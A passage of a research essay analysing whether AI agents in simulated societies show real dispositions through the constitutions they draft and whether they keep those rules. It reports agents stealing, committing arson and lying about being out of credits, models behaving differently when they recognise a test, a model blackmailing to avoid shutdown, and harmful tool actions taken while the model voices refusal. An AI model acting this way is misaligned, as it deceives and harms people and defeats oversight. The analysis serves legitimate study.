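But their own figures complicate that explanation. Loyalty, which safety training has no obvious reason to suppress, drew a larger average penalty among the paragons (3.43) than cruelty did among the villains (3.33), so some traits may just be hard to act. Results also differed a good deal between versions of one developer's model. GLM-4.6 was the best villain of the 18 and GLM-4.5 came eleventh, so neither rank is a reliable guide to GLM-4.5-Air, which played Z-AI's stubborn Hegemon. The ranking did not include Mistral.

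Another possible explanation is that Mistral Small, a model of modest size, is weak at role-play. Safety training should not stop a model from playing a libertarian who objects to collective duties, yet Mistral's Libertarian opposed only 3% of provisions and Elephant's opposed none. A specific aversion to authoritarianism would not explain that, but a general habit of agreeing, or an inability to sustain any dissenting role, would explain both rows of the table. (It is also possible that these two families wrote constitutions a libertarian would like.) Weak role-play is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the Hegemon's collapse. A habit of agreeing would be a disposition too, but we would learn little from it about which laws the model favours.

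Researchers could better tell the readings apart by adding a harmless but equally stubborn persona, such as a pedant who opposes every clause longer than twelve words. If Mistral played the pedant faithfully and still couldn't play the Hegemon, an aversion to authoritarian rule would become the better explanation.

Even in the model families that played the Hegemon well, its presence had no measurable effect on the constitutions' mix of themes or their distance from human law. Neither measure would detect a Hegemon who weakened a right without changing the right's subject. A lone debater also had no control over the draft, so this result is weak evidence that the models resisted authoritarian ideas.

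### One role, two models

Emergence World allows the opposite comparison, between different models in the same role. Kade, the risk researcher, broke rules in 0.07% of actions on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% on Grok in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates vary with the model and not the role.

The two Kades also had different neighbours, and neighbours affect how often agents break rules. Grok's agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. If the mixed town had cut a Grok-driven Kade's rate by the same factor of ten, that Kade would have broken rules in about 0.36% of its actions, or 15 times over the 4,122 actions that Claude's Kade took there. Claude's Kade broke them three times. The model probably still makes a difference, but a much smaller one than the factor of fifty in the original comparison.

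All three violations were responses to Flora, which ran on Gemini in that town and had set fire to Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. It is fairer to compare that result with the all-Grok town, because both Kades lived among copies of their own model, though only one had peaceful neighbours.

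An agent's role, or something else particular to the agent, also matters more than Akkil and colleagues' conclusion implies. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten violations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, whose role includes the words "Take what you can", committed nine of them, and Genome, the scientist, committed none. The three Gemini agents' violation rates ranged from 0.6% for Anchor to 7.8% for Flora. Anchor had the lowest rate even though its role is the one that recommends physical confrontations, so the agents weren't simply carrying out their role descriptions.

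Each role in the mixed town was played by only one model, so the effects of role and model can't be separated. Running several mixed towns and rotating the models through the roles would fix that. Violation rates also measure a role like Kade's only indirectly, because it calls for gambles and "controversial laws" but not crime. Comparing the laws that each Kade proposed would be more useful for reading values from rules.

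### A prompt that names the model

In Emergence World, every agent's prompt follows the role description with "Your brain is powered by" and the name of the model. This line therefore varied between the towns too, although Akkil and colleagues call the model the only thing that varied. They do not discuss whether agents acted out what the name suggested to them. That possibility is an inference from the published prompt, and no experiment has yet tested it in these towns.

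The worry is realistic because the models' training data include a lot of writing about AI models. Claude has a public reputation for caution and Grok for irreverence. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A name can evidently lead a model to act as a character it has only read about. The towns' tool descriptions also encourage agents to act in character. For example, agents are instructed to use the arson tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

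Researchers could test for the effect of reputation by running each model under its real name, under another model's name, and with the sentence naming the model deleted from the prompt. If Claude's agents began to steal under Grok's name, or Grok's agents became eager to make laws under Claude's, reputation would explain part of the difference between the towns. If nothing changed, the evidence that the difference comes from the models themselves would be much stronger. One simulated day might be enough, because the Claude town passed its first twelve laws and the Grok town had its first fights on day one.

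Deleting the name would not remove everything the model learned about itself in training. If the name is swapped for another, an agent that recognises the new name as false may conclude that someone is testing it. An invented name such as "Model K" would carry no reputation and give the agent less reason to doubt it.

### When agents recognise a test

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. It scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The classifier may partly detect differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and a distinction inside a model does not necessarily affect its behavior.

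A model's comments about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, in the institute's simulated AI laboratory, a preview of Opus 4.5 brought up testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell evaluation from deployment. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated habitat stopped calling it a simulation in their reports once the researchers removed clues such as placeholder names, but this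 doesn't show that the agents believed it was real.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism* describes an experiment in which adding remarks about being evaluated to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. Across models, openly recognising a test often goes with safer behaviour.

Simulated societies give their agents clear signs that they are simulated. The assemblies' brief describes a "virtual world", and Emergence World's tools refer to the residents as characters. How this affects the agents' behavior is less clear. An agent that thinks the town is a safety test has a reason to behave well and to write generous laws because researchers will read them, while one that thinks it is a game may see no harm in burning down a library. Recognizing the simulation could have contributed to both the Claude town's clean record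 and the Grok town's violence.

After each run, researchers could ask the agents in a separate prompt whether they thought they were in a test, then compare the laws proposed by those that did with the laws proposed by the rest. This would show only a correlation, because more capable models may be better at both spotting tests and drafting laws. Removing the pretence would be more convincing. A company that already runs groups of agents could let them draft the rules for a workspace they actually share, then check whether the same models write the same rules for an imaginary one.

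## Rules copied from human law and from developers' documents

Agents could still copy existing rules even when they share a real workspace, have no personas and see no sign of a test. Their models were trained on constitutions, treaties and data protection law, and some were also trained on a long document in which the developer describes the values it wants the model to have. A rule that merely repeats one of these texts fails the premise about recall, so researchers need a way to detect repetition.

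### Measuring distance from human law

Ricaud and Galushko built such a tool from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specialised model computes from a passage, and passages with similar meaning and wording get lists that point in similar directions. The researchers computed one for each of their 627 clauses and for every passage, about 40 words long, in two collections of human law. One collection contains 187 national constitutions and three human rights texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other contains five digital-rights instruments, among them the EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The distance from a clause $c$ to a collection $K$ is an average over the five nearest passages $p_1, \dots, p_5$ in that collection:

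$$d(c, K) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \cos(c, p_i)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way, so a close imitation has a distance near zero. Ricaud and Galushko also scored each collection against itself to see how much human legal passages differ from one another, and used this to decide what counts as far. The table gives a clause from each corner of the resulting map and what they consider its closest human equivalent.

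| From constitutions | From digital-rights law | Clause, in short | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | near | agents may form collective bargaining units | trade unions |
| far | near | each agent has an encrypted space and holds the only keys | privacy of the home |
| near | far | an elected ombudsman may order temporary protection for agents at risk | ombudsman offices |
| far | far | nobody may reset an agent without its consent, except as a last resort | bodily and mental integrity |

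Equality is the theme closest to human law. One clause forbids denying an agent rights because of its architecture, origin, purpose or learning style, which is the usual form of an equality clause with new grounds listed. The theme of shared resources, which includes the levies on idle computing power, is the farthest from human law.

The levies also show that the distance measure can overstate how new a clause is. The idea behind the clause is a tax, but its measured distance from every human constitution is large because none of them refers to idle processor cycles over a rolling 24-hour window. Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that the distance responds to vocabulary and register as much as to concepts. It can also understate novelty. Clauses on consent to modification are close to digital-rights law as a group, yet they include a right to return to an earlier version of oneself, which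 the researchers consider the nearest thing to a new legal idea in all 40 constitutions.

Human constitutions give another reason for caution, because similar wording only weakly predicts similar provisions. For each of 194 countries, *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues, 2016) ranked the other countries by how many words their constitutions shared with it, and again by how many legal provisions they shared. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.227, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Ricaud and Galushko's measure should do better because it uses embeddings, which capture meaning better than a count of shared words, but nobody has checked it against a list of provisions.

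A large distance doesn't rule out copying, either, because the two collections hold only 195 documents and the models trained on vastly more text, including tax codes, technical manuals, science fiction and articles about rights for AI. Only one clause of the 627 counts as extreme against both collections. It lets an agent use at most 2% of its computing power per day to copy itself, and requires approval from 70% of certain agents for anything beyond routine maintenance. Few constitutions contain anything similar, but the models could have adapted it from the usage quotas that cloud-computing companies often set.

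The measure is more convincing when the match is close, though a close match may come from the brief rather than from training. The Digital Rights Expert could search two of the five digital-rights instruments during the sessions, but not the GDPR. Mistral's agents defined consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", which is the GDPR's wording. They probably reproduced it from training, unless one of the Expert's two books on digital rights quotes it.

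### Familiar doctrines in unfamiliar cases

Changing the question exposes a memorised answer. Applying human law to AI agents changes the question, because agents can be copied, edited or restored. Ricaud and Galushko examined how the drafts dealt with this and identified three kinds of failure.

Ricaud and Galushko use "misfiling" to mean treating something new as the nearest familiar thing. Of 49 clauses on agents altering themselves, 41 make it a right, four restrict it and none bans it. GPT-OSS's agents granted a right to modify "learning objectives, and value-alignment parameters". Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the agents fell back on the human idea of learning. Ten clauses mention learning and changes to code or architecture in the same sentence, and in no session do the agents distinguish adapting to experience from rewriting their own objectives.

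Every model family wrote such rights, so at face value the clauses suggest that all six models favour letting AI systems rewrite their own values, which would be alarming. But if the agents meant learning, the clauses show little more than approval of education. Asking the agents for separate rules on learning and on rewriting objectives would help settle which they meant.

"Non-registration" means extending a doctrine to a case that undermines it without acknowledging the problem. Rules on consent appear in 35 of the 40 sessions, and some require an agent's consent before anyone restores it to an earlier state, merges it with another agent or rewrites its values. Human consent normally assumes that the person who agrees will still be there afterwards. A restored agent has no memory of agreeing, and an agent with new values may reject what the old one accepted. Elephant's agents wrote a right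 to roll back changes while "preserving a verifiable chain of cognitive continuity", but they asserted the continuity in question without supporting it. No clause in any session addresses whether the earlier consent is still binding.

"Hollowing" means keeping a doctrine's language while dropping the institution that makes it work. The main example is the 27 termination clauses that require due process but provide no adjudicator. Only 17 of the 86 clauses on termination name any concrete procedural step. Human constitutions provide for courts, standards of proof and appeals, which the agents could have copied.

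The Secretary's length limit may partly explain the hollowing, and Ricaud and Galushko concede that the debate may have left little room for adjudicators and remedies. Human drafters also separate rights from the bodies that enforce them. The Fifth Amendment to the American constitution guarantees due process without naming a judge, and a different part of the document creates the courts. A clause-by-clause count could therefore miss a tribunal that an assembly set up elsewhere.

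All three failures are evidence of shallow drafting, but weaker evidence of what the models favour. Someone can sincerely believe in consent without having thought about what it means for a person who will wake up different. Doctors and lawyers still disagree about how far instructions a patient wrote before developing dementia should bind their carers. But favouring a rule partly means applying the reason behind it to cases its wording doesn't cover, and the agents did this badly.

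### How much human drafters borrow

Human lawmakers also copy rules, so copied clauses may not be a sign that a model has no values. In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) argued that a society's laws come mainly from other societies rather than from its own experience. In a later chapter of the same name, in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe* (2001), Watson wrote that lawmakers borrow because it saves them from thinking.

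Drafters of constitutions also borrow from earlier ones. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) traces the spread of topics through 591 constitutions written between 1789 and 2008 and describes them as "complex cultural recombinants". Much of what later drafters borrowed came from a small number of these constitutions.

*The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism* (Law and Versteeg, 2011) records which of 60 rights-related provisions appeared in the constitutions of 188 countries each year from 1946 to 2006. By 2006, freedom of religion, freedom of expression, private property and equality each appeared in 97% of constitutions, and 25 provisions appeared in more than 70%. The average constitution contained 19 of the list's 56 substantive rights in 1946 and 33 in 2006.

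Constitutions share a lot of material, but on average they have become slightly less alike. Law and Versteeg measured similarity as the correlation between two constitutions' lists of provisions, and the average over all pairs fell from 0.377 to 0.352. They found that two traits explain 90% of the variation. One is how many rights a constitution contains, and the other is where it lies between a libertarian pole, which stresses protection from the state, and a statist pole, which gives the state broad powers and duties.

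So drafters who borrow heavily can still differ systematically in what they choose to include. Similarly, Rutherford and colleagues found that the wording of constitutions clusters along the lines of the old British, French and Spanish empires, but countries with similar wording often adopt different provisions. Law and Versteeg (2012) also found little evidence that any leading human rights treaty now serves as the dominant model for those choices.

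A generic clause in an agent's constitution, such as a promise of equality, is weak evidence either way about the model's values, just as such a clause does little to distinguish one country from another. Researchers could learn more by scoring the agents' constitutions on a version of Law and Versteeg's list. The list records whether a provision is present, regardless of its wording, so it avoids the main weakness of the embedding measure. Researchers would have to adapt the list first, because some provisions, such as a right to marry, have no obvious use for AI agents.

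### Can an imitation be a disposition?

A person raised to be honest is still honest, and Schwitzgebel's account of attitudes gives no reason to treat a model differently. Where a tendency came from is a separate question from how stable it is.

By Ricaud and Galushko's measure, the limit on self-replication is the most original clause the agents wrote, but it appeared only once, so it is almost no evidence of a lasting tendency. The ban on digital slavery adapts a long-established human right, and it appeared in all 40 constitutions. Borrowed ideas that keep returning are therefore more useful for identifying a model's dispositions than new clauses are.

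A language model has learned from slave codes and emergency decrees as well as bills of rights, and something determines which of them its agents draw on. If the selection is consistent across many situations, it is a tendency of the model, whatever the source of the words. A photocopier has no such tendency, because it copies whatever is on the glass, so it can reproduce the Bill of Rights without favouring free speech.

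Agents could be choosing rules only according to how common they are. A program that drafted constitutions by picking provisions at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the world's constitutions, would write a respectable bill of rights without having any preferences. The rules worth attention are those that agents write much more or much less often than this program would.

By that standard the assemblies were selective. The eight provisions that nearly every assembly adopted include none of the four rights found in 97% of national constitutions, although freedom of expression falls under one of the broader themes the assemblies share. This is probably largely because their brief was to set out the rights of AI agents, who have more use for guaranteed computing power than for freedom of religion. The brief can't explain differences between models that were given the same one,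 but differences in their training text could. Mistral is a French company, so its agents may quote the GDPR just because its training data contain more European law.

An experimenter could make the sources equally available by putting them in the prompt. The prompt might give the agents three real clauses on the same subject, similar in length but opposed in aim, and require them to adapt one. A model's agents might keep choosing, for example, the clause that protects debtors, and then the one that protects tenants. If they did so even after the experimenter shuffled the order and moved the story to another world, the copying would be good evidence of a disposition.

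A stable imitation may still suit its new setting badly. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a pattern, such as conforming to a majority, that a model reproduces without the rewards and penalties that once maintained it in human communities. Without the circumstances that made the habit useful, the model may conform where it has nothing to gain. The agents' consent rules look similar, because they apply a safeguard for people to beings that someone can restore from a backup.

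Comparing base and fine-tuned models, as Anagnou and Salge propose, would help show where a tendency comes from. In the conformity experiment they discuss, instruction tuning made a large difference to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only a slight one to Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models had conformed little to start with. To compare the laws that models write, researchers would have to give both versions the same task in the same format. Since a base model only continues text, each version might complete a document that begins with the title of a constitution and the words "Article 1". A rule that appears only in the fine-tuned version's drafts probably comes from the developer's later training, while a rule in both probably comes from pre-training. Researchers would still need to vary the brief to test whether the rule is stable.

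### Documents that developers write for their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes what Claude should value and how it should behave. Anthropic writes that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. If agents running on these models draft a constitution, they may repeat what their developers taught them. In Claude's case the borrowing could be circular, because the list of authors for *Claude's Constitution* includes "several Claude models".

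Human law can also influence a model through such documents. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shorter 2023 constitution took principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A clause that resembles the Universal Declaration might therefore come from pre-training, the developer's document, or both.

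Resemblance to a developer's document is easy to overinterpret. One of Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies forbade consolidating processing power "into a single, monolithic entity", though none of the assemblies is known to have run on Claude. If a town of Claude agents banned monopolies on computing power, a reader might trace the ban to the 2026 constitution, which tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Adding the developers' documents to the distance measure as a third collection would be simple. Applying the measure to several developers' models would then show whether Claude's agents write rules closer to Anthropic's text than other agents do.

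Anthropic has published some evidence on whether training on such a document does more than teach a model to recite it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a fictional scenario in which an AI faces shutdown and learns that the employee responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Training on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with this kind of blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good responses.

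When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included reasoning about the AI's values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas but faced no temptation itself, worked at least as well.

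Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the document better also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the models had different amounts of training, and more training could improve recall and conduct separately. The drop in blackmail is stronger evidence, since reciting a document would not by itself stop a model from threatening someone.

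Two other findings suggest that the lesson is incomplete. Models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The residents of Emergence World have names like Flora and Kade, so some of what Anthropic taught Claude may not influence them, although their prompts also name the underlying model. Researchers could check this by asking agents to draft one constitution that they would want and another that Claude would want. Large differences would suggest that the agents partly recited the second from training.

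The developer's choice of document can change how a model behaves even when the alternatives have much in common. Abiri describes an earlier experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. Roughly half of their version overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

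These results weaken the objection that agents are only repeating their training. Training on a text can change what a model does in situations the text doesn't cover, which is much of what we mean by a disposition. The results also limit how far we can generalize from one model to others. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, so a value found in the public Claude may be missing from those models.

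### Games the models already know

A model can also copy an answer because it recognises the problem. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the instructions for the naming game and asked each model ten times whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that players should repeat a successful choice, though fewer predicted the final outcome.

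In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues point out that the models had recognised a slightly different game. When asked, every model they tested described a game against a single opponent, not a population. GPT-4.1 predicted that players would "lock in" after their first success. That is sensible with one partner, but in a population it would prevent agreement, because different pairs would lock in different letters. Recognising a game also doesn't prove that a model uses what it remembers when it plays.

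The reply is persuasive for the naming game, but less so for rule-writing experiments. Textbooks recommend limits on fishing and penalties for free-riders, so an agent that recognises a shared lake or a public goods game can repeat those recommendations. Anagnou and Salge note that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues even tell their agents, in the prompt, that they are playing a public goods game. Ashery and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. In informal tests in 2024, most models gave the literature as the basis for their choices, although models' explanations of their choices are not very reliable.

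People also act on what they have been taught. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts. A student who learned about overfishing and then votes for catch limits may well care about the lake, but we can't conclude that from the vote alone.

Renaming a familiar game may not hide it. Kutasov and colleagues had a better safeguard against models remembering their particular test, because the models they used had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Researchers could also design a game where the textbook answer is wrong. For example, the agents could share a lake where the fish multiply so fast that they run out of food and die unless someone catches half of them every season. Voting for catch limits would show that the agents were reciting the textbook answer, while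 voting for minimum catches would show that they understood the problem. In the second case, how their law divided the extra work would reveal the most, because they couldn't copy that from a textbook.

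## Whether agents keep the rules they write

Agents may vote for a fair division of the fishing before any of them has fished. Whether they then follow the rule matters, because a disposition to favour a rule should predict conduct. Suppose a model's agents keep writing laws against lying but lie as often as agents that never wrote one. The laws then predict only that the agents will write more like them. That would be a disposition to draft a certain sort of text, which is much less interesting than a disposition to favour honesty.

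### Endorsing, obeying and enforcing

An agent endorses a rule by proposing it, voting for it or defending it, and enforces it by acting against others who break it. People often endorse, obey or enforce a rule without doing the other two. For example, a driver can support the speed limit and still speed, and a referee can penalise players under a rule she would abolish if she could.

Obedience is harder to interpret in agents than in people because the law is usually in every agent's prompt, and developers train models to follow the instructions they find there. An agent that votes for a seven-token minimum and then contributes seven tokens may favour the minimum, or it may just be following its prompt, as it would have done if its opponents had written the law. Conduct where the law does not exist is a cleaner test. If a model favours honesty, its agents should mostly tell the truth before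 anyone proposes an honesty law, and in towns that never pass one.

Agents usually have to give something up to enforce a rule, so enforcement can be better evidence of their values than a vote. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in agent societies, highlights a game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could join a group with sanctions or one without. The reasoning models systematically chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o's agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. Joining that group exposes an agent to punishment, unlike writing a penalty into an imaginary bill of rights. However, the group also offered extra tokens, so an agent could have joined for those. *PAVE* adds that none of the studies it reviews on this subject withdrew enforcement partway through to see whether compliance changed. Doing so would help distinguish agents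 that favour a rule from those that only avoid fines.

Asking models about enforcement provides weaker evidence than watching whether they enforce rules. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives models a dilemma about reporting someone, then asks both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?". The two questions separate approving of enforcement from being willing to do it, but the second answer is still only what the model says it would do.

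### Words and deeds in tests of single models

Agents' stated commitment to a rule can be too uniform to predict whether they will keep it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on three models rated their commitment to a policy, and every rating counted as strong or absolute. Under pressure, the agents broke the policy in 2.9% of runs on Gemma, 5.5% on DeepSeek and 6.2% on GLM. A reader could not have told from the ratings alone which runs would break the policy or which model was the most reliable. The universal ban on digital slavery in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies has the same weakness.

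Some models object to an action while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examines 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, and in 8.57% of them the model took a harmful action while refusing or raising an ethical objection in its text. Anyone who read only the text would have recorded all these cases as refusals. The rate was 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout and about 1% for a recent Mistral Small. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so they have no rate. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote constitutions in both the assemblies and the public goods game, had a rate of 21.6%, but that is only eight cases out of 37.

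In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar split in a model that had attacked a real software project during one of its tests. When researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often judged the attack harmful.

The gap also appears in everyday choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The average correlation between answers and choices was only 0.32. Earlier comparisons that Freedman and Toni review also found that models' stated preferences differ substantially from their choices.

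The correlation of 0.32 between the models' questionnaire answers and their choices does not show that they are hypocritical. The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, and they matched the average human choices just as closely. This suggests that the situations made some options look sensible whatever the chooser's values, which would lower the correlation with any questionnaire. The models were also choosing the best way to handle someone else's problem, so they gave up nothing by choosing well.

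What agents do can be unstable too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents removed themselves from the community from 2.5% to 91%. Few choices could be more serious for an agent, yet a researcher who had seen only one of those figures would probably have reported a firm disposition. Experimenters therefore need to vary the brief when they study what agents do, as they do when they study what agents write.

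### Crimes and false pleas in Emergence World

The towns of Emergence World provide a much longer record. The table combines crime totals that Akkil and colleagues published on their company's website with the results of an audit for deception.

| Town | Crimes | Suspected lies | Confirmed | Rejected | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 | 18, plus 11 in experiments | 0 | 0 |
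| Mixed | 352 | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 683 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 183 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. The Gemini and Grok towns each had roughly 46 crimes per day, but Grok's residents were all dead within four days.

The Claude town's clean record is evidence about the model, because every town had the same prohibitions and the same means of breaking them. But the rules came from the experimenter's brief, which already described violence and theft as criminal, and not from Claude's agents. *Guardrails Between Agents*, which rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's released material, reports that complaints to the police had no effect and that no crime led to punishment. Claude's agents therefore kept the rules without any actual penalties, although the tool descriptions did warn of consequences.

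The same agents told more confirmed lies than those of any other town. In nearly every case, an agent messaged several neighbours to say that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one. The town's ledger, which records every transfer of credits, showed that the agent still had some.

These pleas did not break the falsifiability standard that the town passed on its first day. Its title suggests that it requires public research claims to be testable. A plea for credits isn't research, and "I have no credits" is testable anyway. It is unclear whether the agents broke any other rule. On the website, Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but their audit defines it as conduct that breaks no explicit rule, and the seed constitution doesn't mention it. They also didn't measure whether agents complied with the 32 articles the Claude town added, so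 the best-known case of agents making laws includes almost no data on whether they kept them.

The conduct of Claude's agents fits the falsifiability law fairly well. The 11 lies that the audit set aside belonged to declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues note that the town's falsifiability articles rewarded this. Better evidence comes from the mixed town, where a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions on day 12 and registered four predictions, with probabilities, so that others could score them later. Lovely's role was to build community and preserve the town's history, which doesn't explain the predictions. A similar law in the mixed town might explain them, as might the brief, which praises science in every town. Conduct like this is still worth looking for, because it follows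 the reason behind a rule in a town that isn't known to have passed it.

### What the audit can support

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flagged possible deception. The researchers then checked each flag against the ledger, the votes and the action logs. This check was essential because the model had flagged some agents for telling the truth. One agent in the Gemini town correctly complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, but the model marked the complaint as fabricated. All four flags against Claude's agents in the mixed town were for honest offers to pay for votes, which may be objectionable but aren't lies.

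The ranking of the towns is less certain than the individual cases. The classifier counted each message separately, so one plea to five neighbours became five flags, and the Claude town's 29 flags come from only about six episodes. Akkil and colleagues do not give the number of episodes for the other towns. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed town were real lies, that town would have 21 lies and the Claude town would no longer lead. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in about four days, which is also close to the Claude town's daily rate. False pleas about credits are the easiest lies to catch, because they can be checked against a ledger.

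The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town during the first nine days. A one-week experiment would have found strict standards of evidence, no crime and no lies. The later lies might reflect a change in the agents, or just a shortage of credits that gave them more reason to beg.

Agents can also propose more misconduct than they carry out, so reading only the Grok agents' messages would have made their legislature look corrupt. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In one trade, no credits changed hands, and in the other, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the money.

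### Agents in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's neighbours change how well it behaves, an effect they call normative drift. In their two main examples, the violation rate of Grok's agents fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, while Claude's agents went from no violations to three.

The drop for Grok is large, but the two figures cover different roles. The first is an average over all ten roles and the second covers only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. Anchor, whose role calls for physical confrontations, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. In two of the studies in *Guardrails Between Agents*, which used a newer version of Grok for every agent, Anchor committed 86% and 90% of all crimes. If Anchor's share of the violations in the original Grok town was $s$ and all ten agents were equally active, the other nine broke rules at an average rate of

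$$4.6\% \times \frac{1 - s}{0.9}.$$

With $s$ between 0.86 and 0.90, this is 0.5 to 0.7%, so Anchor's absence would explain nearly the whole drop. That probably overstates Anchor's effect, because Kade broke rules in 3.6% of its actions in the original Grok town, so crime there must have been more widely spread. A fair comparison would include only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns.

The evidence that Claude changed is weaker. The website describes Claude's agents as having "adopted coercive tactics", and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Lovely used no such tactics, and Kade's three violations, all against the arsonist Flora, form a single episode on day 10. At a rate of one episode per 4,122 actions, an agent whose tendencies had not changed would have about a 64% chance of no episodes in the 1,826 actions that Kade took in the Claude town.

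Kade's situation had also changed, since nobody in the Claude town burned down houses. Kade may always have been disposed to retaliate against an arsonist. If it had learned a norm of stealing, it should also have stolen from neighbours who had done nothing to it, and it didn't. Researchers could test for this disposition by adding a scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents. If one of them robbed only the arsonist, there would be no need to suppose that Kade had learned anything from its badly behaved neighbours.

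The lies make normative drift harder to believe in Claude's case. The audit confirmed no lies by Claude's agents in the mixed town, although they had told 18 in their own. If the neighbours are to blame for Kade's thefts, then by the same reasoning they also made Claude's agents more honest. A simpler explanation is that these events are rare. Six episodes among ten agents is about one for every two agents, so it isn't surprising that a particular pair had none.

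Some of the numbers also disagree. The website gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper gives 237 violations. One table in the paper gives Flora 28 arsons, but the narrative of the same run gives 56. Both discrepancies might come from counting Flora twice. The table gives Flora 114 violations, and adding another 114 to 237 makes 351, one short of the website's total. This could be a coincidence. If the larger numbers are right and the number of actions is unchanged, Gemini's agents broke rules in about 6.4% of their actions in the mixed town, instead of 4.2%. Their rate among copies of themselves was 5.3%, so the mixed town would have made them break rules more often, not less. Emergence AI has now released its logs of tool calls, and counting Flora's fires there should show which numbers are right.

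Even correct totals would describe only one run of each town. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that in open-ended simulations, a small variation in one agent can change the course of the whole simulation. Five runs of the rebuilt town under identical rules had 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes, so a tenfold difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. "The group changes the agent" is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is very little evidence for it so far.

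### Breaking a rule one supports

People also break laws they sincerely support. Many drivers, for example, want speed limits but exceed them when they are late. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports a correlation of only 0.41 between its 47 human participants' choices and their own stated values, not much higher than the models' 0.32. So a few breaches cannot disprove a disposition in a model unless they would also disprove it in a person.

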